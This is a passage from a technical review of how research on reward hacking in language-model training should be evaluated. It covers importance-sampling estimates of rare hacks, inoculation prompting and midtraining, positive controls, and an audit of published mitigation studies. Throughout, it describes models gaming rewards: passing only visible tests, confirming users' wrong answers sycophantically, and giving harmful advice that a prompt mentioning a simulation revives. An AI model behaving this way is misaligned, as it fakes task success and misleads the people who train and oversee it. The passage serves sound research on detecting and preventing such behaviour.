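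Asking a model to hack doesn't show whether training would reinforce or suppress the hack. To test that, we can take the model trained with the intervention, fine-tune it briefly on hacking solutions until it hacks in perhaps 5% of its responses, and then resume reinforcement learning both with and without the intervention. If hacking dies out with the intervention and spreads without it, the intervention suppresses the hack even after the model has found it. If hacking spreads in both runs, the earlier low rate probably came from missing exploration. To measure the effect of the extra fine-tuning itself, we can also fine-tune a control model on the same number of honest solutions.

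The dose of introduced hacks has to be large enough. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% hacking in the number game after Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks. After fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions with 5% hacks, it reached about 80%. The second set had fewer hacks (about 100, compared with 187) but a larger share of them. If only the first set had been tested, we might have concluded that this model resists hacking.

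### Estimating hacks too rare to count

In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of rare hacks without waiting for them to appear. The method, importance sampling, makes hacks more common in the sample and then corrects for having done so. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks without any written reasoning. They let this copy, the donor, write the first few words of reasoning for a problem, and the original model continued from there. For one problem, the estimate is

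p̂ = (1/m) Σ E_i · p(y_i) / q(y_i)

where m is the number of attempts, y_i is the opening, and E_i is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The original model would write the opening with probability p(y_i), and the donor with probability q(y_i). If the donor is 10,000 times more likely to write a particular opening, a hack that follows it counts as only one ten-thousandth of a hack.

They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on exploits, and compared the estimates with direct counts, usually from 64 samples per problem.

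| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Rate in direct samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The early estimates are far too low, by a factor of about 100,000 at checkpoint 1, and some late ones exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early error would be dangerous in practice because a run of 102,400 rollouts would almost certainly contain no hacks at the estimated rate, but about 30 at the measured rate.

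This is probably because most early hacks looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The donor's openings steered the model toward deliberate hacking, which was not how it usually arrived at a hack early on. Prompts that ask for a hack could miss accidental discoveries for the same reason.

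Direct counting also gave no early warning of four types of exploit. None appeared before checkpoint 25, although the researchers took roughly 4,000 samples at each earlier checkpoint they measured. By checkpoint 228, the model used these exploits in 44% of attempts.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which hacking later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made separating the cases much easier than predicting hacking in a real run. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so the training data included hacks and the model didn't have to discover them.

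### When less exploration is a fair way to prevent hacking

Keeping a model from ever sampling a hack is a legitimate form of prevention if the model still explores honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues removed the fine-tuning examples of the hack, which taught the model to try it, and the model still learned the task.

A general loss of variety also makes a model less likely to sample correct solutions to hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its rollouts and hacks it in 0.09%. With 16 rollouts, it has a 28% chance of sampling at least one correct solution and a 1.4% chance of sampling a hack. With four rollouts, these chances fall to 8% and 0.4%. The chance of sampling a hack falls by a factor of about four, but the chance of sampling a correct solution, which training needs, falls by nearly as much.

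Deng and colleagues confirmed one side of this trade-off in real training, where using more rollouts per problem could make reward hacking start earlier. Using few rollouts may therefore delay hacking but also make the model learn less from its hardest problems. Lower sampling temperatures and strong KL penalties carry the same risk when they make all unusual responses rarer. To test whether one of these restrictions reduces learning, we can close the loophole and compare how many hard problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, with and without the restriction.

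Even targeted protection depends on the scale of training. A hack that occurs in one in a million rollouts will probably not appear in a run of 102,400 rollouts, but almost certainly will in a run of ten million.

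## Checking that wanted behaviour was still learned

A laboratory test usually includes a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result, because a negative result means little if the test isn't working. In training, a positive control is something the model should still learn despite the intervention. If the model learns it but doesn't learn the unwanted behaviour, it is less likely that the intervention reduced learning in general.

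In the LeetCode environment, programming skill can serve as the control. Controls matter even more for interventions that let the model train on bad examples and only try to prevent the bad behaviour after training. Inoculation prompting is the best known of these.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leaves the responses unchanged. Suppose the example solutions to some programming problems just return the value that a visible test expects. The developer adds an instruction to write code that works only for that test, fine-tunes the model on these examples, and leaves the instruction out afterwards. If the model already hacks when told to, fitting these examples requires little change to its default behavior. Khalifa and colleagues saw this pattern in their number game, where the model hacked almost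 only when prompted to.

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four tasks that each taught a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mostly studied pairs of simple traits and emergent misalignment.

The added prompt may reduce the unwanted behaviour only because it reduces learning overall. This is a particular worry with long, detailed prompts, which make the training examples look very different from ordinary use. To check this, we can plot wanted learning against unwanted learning, and train another model with an unrelated prompt of the same length.

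A simple formula from Wichers and colleagues helps to show what is at stake. Let T₀ be how often the starting model shows a trait with a normal prompt, and T_s how often it does so with the inoculation prompt. Training with the inoculation prompt raises the second rate to T*. With a normal prompt, the trained model then shows the trait at a rate of

T₀ + k(T* − T_s)

where k is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. A prompt can reduce the unwanted behavior by raising T_s, which leaves training less to teach, or by lowering k, which means that less of the training carries over. Lowering k can cost the model wanted skills too.

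In the following invented example, the unwanted behavior starts at 5% and training raises it to 90% with the training prompt in place. A wanted skill rises from 20% to 60%, and no prompt affects it before training.

| Training prompt | Unwanted behavior when prompted, before training | k | Unwanted behavior afterwards, normal prompt | Wanted skill afterwards, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
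| Normal | 5% | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Asks for the behavior | 60% | 1 | 35% | 60% |
| Asks for the behavior, in an odd format | 60% | 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| Unrelated and very odd | 5% | 0.2 | 22% | 28% |

If we measured only the unwanted behavior, the unrelated prompt would look better than the prompt in the second row, even though the second-row prompt causes no loss of learning. We can see the difference by also measuring the wanted skill. This calculation assumes that k is the same for both traits, which may not be true. Wichers and colleagues present their formula only as a rough approximation, and they keep their own prompts simple so that more of the training carries over.

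The formula predicts that prompts that produce more of the unwanted behavior before training will inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of the five cases they tested. We wouldn't expect this relationship if the prompts worked only by reducing how much carries over. But the comparison includes neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between those prompts and the inoculation prompts. A follow-up, *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* (2026), reports that prompting is ineffective against new capabilities and traits that are hard to elicit, which also fits the formula. Its method replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights that carry the unwanted trait during training.

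### What the four tasks show

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2-7B without instruction training on programming problems where every example solution was a hack. A response counts as correct if it passes the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passes only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model. This improvement shows that it learned something from the hacked examples, which Wichers and colleagues think was Python syntax and how to follow instructions. With the other two prompts, the model did no better than before training, so these results don't rule out a loss of learning. When half of the examples were correct solutions, the models trained with each of the inoculation prompts beat the starting model.

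Four unrelated instructions, such as using only lowercase letters or following a Python style guide, served as placebos, as random penalties do for a monitor. They worked much less well, so a changed prompt alone can't explain most of the result.

This was also the only case where the formula failed, because no inoculation prompt made the starting model hack. Under the formula, the whole reduction would therefore come from a lower k. But when asked to hack after training, the model did so about as readily as one trained without inoculation. It had evidently learned the hack, and the wording of the training prompt determined when the model used it.

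The second task, which tests sycophancy, comes closest to providing the plot needed to address the objection. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 examples in which the user suggests the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each example, the model praises the user, confirms the answer and then works it out. They measured sycophancy as the share of wrong suggestions that the model confirms, and capability as its accuracy when the user suggests no answer.

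Most prompts that told the model to treat the user as correct substantially reduced sycophancy and slightly reduced capability. They also improved accuracy on a different arithmetic task, which would be surprising if the model had learned less overall. The exact wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

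Other prompts, which asked the model to praise the user, reduced praise but in most cases left the model at least as likely to confirm wrong answers. A general loss of learning should have reduced both habits, since the model learned them from the same responses. This is stronger evidence than the small loss of capability, because the model clearly learned one unwanted habit while the prompt suppressed another.

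The plot doesn't include earlier checkpoints of the run without inoculation, so we can't tell whether stopping that run early would have worked as well.

In the third task, Llama 3 8B predicts how positive a restaurant review is. In the training data, reviews that mention ambiance are always positive and the others never are, while in the test data this is reversed. The inoculated models were much more accurate than both the starting model and a model trained with the normal prompt. They must have learned something useful about reviews, because otherwise they would only have matched the starting model. Models trained with prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

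**Angry replies.** The last task taught Qwen2-7B to write persuasive but toxic replies to posts on Reddit. Four of the five inoculation prompts made the replies less toxic than a baseline that asked for respectful replies only at test time, and persuasiveness rose slightly. However, a language model judged persuasiveness, and Wichers and colleagues suspect that it rates polite replies as more persuasive. If so, Qwen2-7B could score higher on the positive control by becoming less toxic, without learning anything about persuasion.

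They also trained with inoculation prompts on clean data, which corresponds to running an intervention without a loophole. Task performance did not fall significantly. On the clean Reddit data, however, inoculation made the model worse at following instructions on a standard test, a decline that the persuasiveness score didn't show.

The effect may also fade with more training. In preliminary experiments with the programming and Reddit tasks, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts prevented less of the unwanted behavior when training lasted longer. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's understanding of the prompt. But the effect would also fade if the intervention only slowed learning, so we would need to track the wanted skill over a longer run too.

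### Training on two traits at once

Tan and colleagues rewrote the solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on these solutions and applied them to unrelated questions. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt said that the model always capitalizes, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

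Each trait is wanted in one run and unwanted in the other, so one trait being easier to learn can't explain both results. Since every response contains both traits, a prompt that made the model ignore the examples would have removed both.

In a second experiment, half of the responses were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had an inoculation prompt. The model learned to answer in French, but this result is less informative because deleting the Spanish examples should have had the same effect.

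Even in the first experiment, inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 less likely to use capitals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't appear to have this problem, but its result depended heavily on the test prompt, as the table shows.

| Qwen2.5-7B trained on capitalized Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | The same, with "Be concise." added |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculated against Spanish: capitalized English | 35% | 75% |
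| Inoculated against capitals: ordinary Spanish | 100% | 96% |

With the first test prompt, only 35% of the responses were in capitalized English, the wanted combination, and another 4% were in ordinary Spanish. The published figures don't break down the remaining 61%. Responses in ordinary English would mean the model had learned neither trait, while responses in capitalized Spanish would mean the inoculation had failed. A positive control needs counts for all four combinations to distinguish these outcomes.

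Tan and colleagues also tracked the probability of single-word answers during training. A model that has learned only to write in capitals should answer "WATER" when asked for the common word for H₂O, and one that has learned only Spanish should answer "Agua". With inoculation against Spanish, the probability of all-caps English answers quickly rose to nearly 1, while the probability of normally capitalized Spanish answers soon stopped rising. So the inoculation didn't seem to slow the learning of capitals much.

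Fine-tuning models on insecure code normally causes emergent misalignment. In one experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions, but the models still wrote insecure code when tested without that prompt. Nobody would want this behaviour in practice, but it serves as a positive control here because it confirms that the models learned from the examples.

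Another of their prompts, which described a programmer whose code often contains subtle errors, also worked. A placebo with almost the same wording but no mention of errors did not, so the prompt's length and style don't explain the result, at least in this case.

Tan and colleagues also compared scores on general knowledge and science tests, which didn't differ significantly between models trained with and without inoculation. These scores can reveal damage, but they aren't positive controls. The starting model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned ones, so a model that had learned nothing from the examples would have passed this check most easily.

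### Learned, but only with the training prompt

A model can learn a wanted trait and still not show it under a normal prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a prompt repeated throughout training can become a condition for everything the model learns there. The model then shows the trained behaviour, both wanted and unwanted, when it sees that prompt and its old behaviour otherwise.

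Riché and Warncke couldn't determine the exact size of the effect, which seemed to depend strongly on the setup. Many paraphrases of the training prompt sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often considerably weakened the suppression of the unwanted ones.

If a skill appears only with the training prompt, a developer who never uses that prompt is no better off than if the model hadn't learned the skill. But more training would help a model that has learned too little, and might not help one that shows its skills only with the training prompt. We can distinguish the two cases by measuring both traits with and without that prompt.

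### Inoculation Midtraining

O'Brien, Young and colleagues made all four of these measurements in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), but they studied misalignment, mainly harmful advice, rather than reward hacking. They wanted to replace the inoculation prompt with a new token that has no meaning until developers teach it one.

They started from the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and trained it in three stages:

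1. Midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, used 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and as much ordinary pretraining text. In the documents, AI systems misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it.
2. Fine-tuning on 200,000 ordinary conversations taught the model to work as a chat assistant. These never mentioned the token.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations taught it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt stating that it was in quarantine mode.

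In four of the five versions of the last dataset, the bad advice was also written in a harmless style: German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. The style is the positive control, and the model learns it from the same responses as the bad advice. The researchers then evaluated the model without the token on 280 new advice questions and six broader tests of misalignment.

| Training and test prompt | Bad advice on new questions | Broader misalignment |
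|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, normal test prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Inoculation Midtraining, normal test prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same model, told it is in "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same model, told it is in "quarantine mode" in plain English | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The model without midtraining was given the same quarantine prompts, written in ordinary tokens, so the wording alone doesn't explain the drop from 0.49 to 0.21. All four styles still carried over to new questions, though capitals and verse carried over less than they did with ordinary inoculation prompting.

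Adding the new token to the test prompt raised misalignment to roughly the level of the model without midtraining, while the styles became only a little more common. So the model had learned to give bad advice but did not give most of it under the normal prompt. This is much better evidence against a loss of learning than the low rate of 0.21, or even the styles, alone. It is less reassuring for safety, because mentioning a simulation was enough to bring back most of the bad advice.

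The meaning of the midtraining documents explains only part of the improvement. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which quarantine mode made no difference, or made the AI turn every conversation to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. These harmless documents never associated the token with bad behavior, but they still reduced bad advice by 9 percentage points on average and broader misalignment by 13. The documents about unsafe behavior reduced them by 31.5 and 20 points. The harmless documents therefore produced about 30% of the reduction in bad advice and two thirds of the reduction in broader misalignment.

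The results also varied with the amount of data and the size of the model. The rate of bad advice was higher with 1.8 billion tokens of documents, at 0.38, than with 300 million. The method wasn't consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but hardly changed the advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented more bad advice than any version of midtraining and preserved the styles better.

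### When training may not have got far enough

O'Brien and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO for 2,000 steps of 64 rollouts each. In the first environment, a judge rewarded the model for dangerous advice. With no intervention, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The model with documents on all the unsafe topics showed near-zero misalignment in every seed when tested without the token, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one seed.

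All of those seeds started from the same midtrained model. When the researchers repeated the midtraining with a new, equally large sample of documents, the protection was far weaker. The consistent result across seeds may therefore be partly due to luck in the first midtraining run.

Some runs began to give bad advice several hundred steps later than others that differed only in seed, and some never did. Every run had the same number of steps, so the researchers warn that a low final rate of bad advice may mean "merely that RL had not got far". This explanation is especially hard to rule out for the midtrained models, because they tried risky advice later than the models with inoculation prompts.

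The remedy is to test each checkpoint with the training prompt as well as without it.

| Bad behavior with the training prompt | Bad behavior without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model learned the behavior, and the intervention didn't contain it |
| High | Low | The model learned the behavior, and the intervention contained it |
| Low | Low | The model hasn't learned the behavior, so the test is uninformative |

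We also have to test the starting model with the training prompt. If the model already gives dangerous advice when the prompt asks for it, a high rate of such advice after training doesn't show that training had any effect.

A second environment included a positive control. Each prompt combined a request for advice with formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks or ending every sentence with a certain word. The model earned half its reward for dangerous advice and half for following the instructions. Instruction following improved steadily in all runs, by about the same amount with and without the training prompt.

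Several models midtrained on the harmless documents also ended this training with low misalignment, but only because they had never become very misaligned. Their misalignment was about the same with and without the token throughout training, so the token contained very little of it. If we had looked only at the final rates and the instruction following, we would have concluded that these models had learned the wanted skill and avoided the unwanted behaviour.

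This positive control failed to give a warning because instruction following rose smoothly from the start, while bad advice appeared at unpredictable times. A model can therefore make good progress on following instructions before it has begun to learn to give bad advice.

Adding formatting instructions to the test questions made the midtrained models give noticeably more misaligned answers even without the token, probably because training had always paired such instructions with dangerous advice. The added instructions had little effect on models with ordinary inoculation prompts.

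We can't assume the results would be the same for reward hacking. In this environment, dangerous advice and instruction following earn separate rewards, so a model can improve at both. But hacking tends to replace honest work, so letting a model hack during training may give it less practice at the skill we want to preserve.

### An easy skill can hide a loss of learning

A model may need only a few examples to learn one behavior and thousands to learn another. Suppose the share of a behavior that it has learned after n steps is

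1 − e^(−n/τ)

where τ is larger for behaviors that take longer to learn. An intervention that makes all learning four times slower reduces 400 steps of training to the equivalent of 100. With invented values of τ, the results are as follows.

| Behavior | τ in steps | Learned normally | Learned with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy wanted style | 20 | 100% | 99% |
| Unwanted behavior | 200 | 86% | 39% |
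| Hard wanted skill | 400 | 63% | 22% |

The intervention only slows learning, and the model loses about two thirds of the hard skill. Plotting the unwanted behaviour against the easy style would make the intervention look highly selective, because it more than halves the unwanted behaviour and hardly affects the easy style.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their model had probably learned the styles in pretraining, so fine-tuning only needed to make it use them. They didn't test whether a model could learn a new skill under their method, such as getting better at software engineering while it has opportunities to hack. The same limit applies to the Spanish and the capital letters in Tan and colleagues' experiments. For these simple traits, the stronger evidence is that either could be suppressed while the other remained.

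We can check whether a positive control is sensitive enough by deliberately reducing learning. In the example, we would train a model without the intervention, but for only a quarter of the steps or at a lower learning rate. The easy style would still be at 99%, so measuring it would not reveal even a large loss of learning. A useful control should fall at least as much as the unwanted behavior does.

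For reward hacking in programming, a suitable control would be a set of problems that the starting model can't solve but the no-loophole run learns to solve. We should test models on these problems with the loophole closed, and report the results separately from those for problems the starting model could already solve, because a large number of easy problems can hide a loss on the difficult ones. The no-loophole run must solve enough of the difficult problems for a loss to be detectable.

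## Auditing the claims of published studies

We can check any study that claims to reduce reward hacking by asking five questions:

1. Do the researchers measure task performance with the loophole closed?
2. Do they include a no-loophole run?
3. Do they vary the strength of their own method and of the methods they compare it with?
4. Do they extend their runs or analyze when hacking begins?
5. Do they compare hacking at equal task performance, or against an early-stopped run?

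A missing control leaves open another explanation for a result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Reading the appendices before calling a control missing is important because two of the five studies below have their most informative comparisons there.

### Preventing a hack without learning anything

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies to merge cars into traffic, set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and give insulin to simulated patients. They also used a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on preference scores. Each proxy reward is flawed. The traffic proxy is average speed, so the policy learned to stop a car on the on-ramp, which kept the highway fast but trapped everyone behind that car.

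The study compared penalties for moving away from a base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. An action penalty compares what the trained and base policies do in each situation, and an occupancy penalty compares the situations they end up in. The table shows median true rewards over five seeds, with each type of penalty at its best strength. K is the share of learning kept, with the base policy as the starting point and training on the true reward as the no-loophole run.

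| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | True reward in training | K, action | K, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 73% | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 1% | 21% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | −3% | 86% |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 18% | 124% |

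In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the action penalty prevented hacking by preventing almost all useful learning, since the resulting policy was only about as good as the base policy. Comparing it only with the run without a penalty would make it look like a success. Even the best occupancy penalty kept only a fifth of the available learning in the pandemic task.

The appendix gives the results for every strength, which rules out a badly chosen setting as the explanation. In the pandemic task, raising the strength of one action penalty from 0.004 to 0.008 moved the median true reward from −34.16 to −12.45. The median stayed near the base policy's score at every higher strength, so no setting both prevented the hack and let the policy improve on the base policy.

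These comparisons are especially important because Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a policy that starts as a copy of the base policy and never changes can't hack.

The paper reports no early-stopped run, and this omission casts the most doubt on its language model result. The model's true score was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with the best penalty on χ² divergence, which punishes unusual responses more heavily, it rose to 16.94. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty achieved no more than early stopping. If the run without a penalty also passed through 16.9 before it collapsed, these penalties would have prevented the collapse without producing a better model than early stopping.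 In one of the five seeds with the KL penalty, the model won only 12% of comparisons against the base model, a failure that the median hides.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) argues that occupancy penalties often can't separate hacking from legitimate improvement at any strength. Suppose a safe policy earns an observed reward of 10, a better honest policy at distance 2 from it earns 14, and a hacking policy at distance 4 earns 30. With a penalty of λ times the distance, the honest policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 8, so no λ makes it the best of the three.

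They did this calculation for policies trained with ten seeds in each of four gridworlds, using two kinds of divergence and two ways of making the policies random. No seed had a suitable λ in one gridworld, and in the other three the share of seeds with one ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the gridworld and the variant.

This calculation is a useful check of the baseline at all penalty strengths, but Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policies under the penalty, so it doesn't rule out a policy that achieves part of the improvement, as Laidlaw and colleagues' policies did. The choice of base policy also matters. For their tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the base policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so staying close to it was a good strategy.

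### Which part of the method did the work?

Opryshko and colleagues propose a different method, in which the agent first learns a reward model from experience without hacks. When it later receives a surprising reward, it simulates further training with and without that experience, and uses its current reward model to score the two resulting policies. If the policy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

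In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each, agents trained with the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reduced learning can't explain that result. In one gridworld, the researchers also tested a version where the extra reward didn't conflict with the task. With no hack to prevent, the method rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

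An appendix shows that a much simpler method often works. The researchers stopped updating the reward model after the initial training, trained the agent on its predictions and left out the simulated comparisons. The simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a sixth, nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward, so the comparisons clearly helped there. The seventh isn't a fair test, because the full method also had access to an accurate model of the world. Without this appendix, we would have credited the simulated comparisons with preventing hacks in tasks where the fixed reward model was enough.

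Opryshko and colleagues found that simulating too few training steps slowed the learning of hacks but did not prevent it. They don't report extending the successful runs, so those agents might also learn to hack if trained longer. Their early-stopped baseline is the policy from the end of the initial training, which did much worse in the robot tasks. A stronger baseline would be an ordinary agent trained further and stopped just before it found the hack.

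For language models, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit a reward model, and a classifier called the auditor to recognize the exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. A new policy then trains on the reward

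R × A^γ

where R is the original reward and γ sets the strength of the intervention. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of three problems. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests. The last row comes from an ablation in which randomly chosen responses served as the auditor's examples of exploits.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
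|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Full auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |
| Auditor with random examples | 49.2% | Not reported | 39.6% | Not reported |

The full auditor preserved about 98% of PPO's gain in helpfulness, and the policy solved slightly more programming problems than it did with PPO alone. This is good evidence that the auditor didn't work only by reducing learning, although the paper doesn't explain how helpfulness was scored.

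The last row is close to a placebo control. That auditor's average AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it could barely recognize exploits. It still achieved 59% of the full auditor's reduction in sycophancy and 45% of its reduction in code gaming, relative to PPO.

A likely reason is that the auditor shrinks rewards even when it has no useful information. If it gives every response A = 0.5 and γ is 2, all rewards fall to a quarter of their size. The KL penalty in training doesn't shrink, so it becomes four times as strong relative to the reward, which would keep the policy closer to its starting point. The results with random examples are indeed only a little better than those with PPO and a KL penalty.

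We would need the missing helpfulness and programming scores to test this explanation. If those scores were as low as with the KL penalty, much of the near-placebo's effect probably came from holding back learning. Even then, the full auditor would have needed useful information about exploits to reduce code gaming further, from 39.6% to 18.4%.

### Improvement over an earlier checkpoint

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes numbers that allow an early-stopped comparison. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 math problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measured true reward on other problems with the loophole closed.

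Their method restricts the directions in which training can change the weights. It starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, the researchers take the K directions in which this training changed the output most. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G with

U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are those directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the ones that changed most. The table shows the true reward with each method.

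| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs (full passes through the training data), the new method's true reward is more than 0.5 higher than that of the model trained without an intervention. But that model had reached 0.505 before it collapsed. With ten directions, the method gains only 0.036 over that peak, and 0.016 over the peak under sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions that small weight changes don't disrupt. If true reward is the share of the 1,498 test problems solved, the difference between two independent scores has a standard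 error of about 0.018. Picking the highest point of each curve adds more uncertainty, and Deng, Huang and colleagues don't report repeating the runs with different random seeds. The method clearly prevented the collapse within this period, but it may not have produced a better model than early stopping would have.

The paper analyzes the onset of hacking. Without an intervention, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one direction, it didn't reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten directions, hacking didn't begin until about step 200. The batch settings imply about 95 steps per epoch if the batch size counts individual rollouts, so the last column corresponds to about step 190. A column for four epochs might show much lower true rewards for five and ten directions. The paper accordingly claims to delay hacking rather than prevent it.

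Two other missing results could change the interpretation. The table doesn't include the starting model's true reward. If it was 0.50, the restricted runs learned very little, but if it was 0.30, they learned a lot. The researchers also trained a model without reward hacking to study how its weights changed, but they don't report its task performance. Providing both scores would take little extra work and would let us calculate what share of the learning the restricted runs kept.

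The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. The results cover different numbers of directions but only one setting each for gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization. Gradient regularization worked well in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, so a stronger setting might have delayed hacking longer here.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing* does not compare its auditor with early-stopped PPO, although the researchers recorded the training curves needed to do so. On a task where models learned to write overly long answers, they report that PPO's true performance peaked early and then declined. In their results table, PPO scores 24.1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, and the auditor scores 25.0. If PPO's peak was also about 25, the auditor may only have matched early stopping.

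For code, Beigi and colleagues write that PPO's true performance fell below its level before reinforcement learning, but their table shows it rising from 31.6% to 37.1%. The text and the table may refer to different measures or checkpoints. Until we know which, we can't tell how large the auditor's gain over PPO on hidden tests was.

An earlier checkpoint is also the natural baseline for methods that repair a model after it has learned to hack. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward a trained model appears to follow by comparing its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The method then splits this reward into features, finds those that are unusually active in known hacks, and retrains the model with those features either unrewarded or penalized.

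In a test with a known true reward, the best version of the repair raised the score from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.95 for the best existing method. If the original run had reached 4.4 before it began to over-optimize, someone with the saved checkpoints could have matched that score by using an earlier checkpoint instead of the repair. The repair could still be useful to someone who has only the final model.

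*IR³* includes a good positive control for excessive caution. The version with the penalty cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. A general loss of refusal behavior would have reduced both. The evidence on general ability is weaker. *IR³* claims in its abstract that the method preserves capabilities to within 3%, but the published knowledge and mathematics scores come from models trained to check the reconstructed reward, not from the repaired models.

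### The studies side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main mitigation studies. "True score" means the researchers used a measure meant to track true quality, but took it with the loophole still open. "No" means the published results don't include the comparison. "Not reported" means neither the main text nor the appendices answer the question. A dash means the question doesn't fit the study's design or wasn't assessed.

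| Study | 1. Loophole closed | 2. No-loophole run | 3. Strength varied | 4. Longer runs or onset | 5. Equal performance or early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | True score | – | Yes | Full curves | Yes |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Yes | Yes | Method only | Easier data only | – |
| Wu and Tang | Yes | Yes | Method only | Unmitigated runs only | No |
| Khalifa and colleagues | True score | – | Penalties only | – | – |
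| Jiang and colleagues | True score | – | Yes | Some runs | – |
| Ackermann and colleagues | True score | Mathematics only | Yes | – | One task |
| Wichers and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Preliminary runs only | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | – | – | Method only | Onset only | – |
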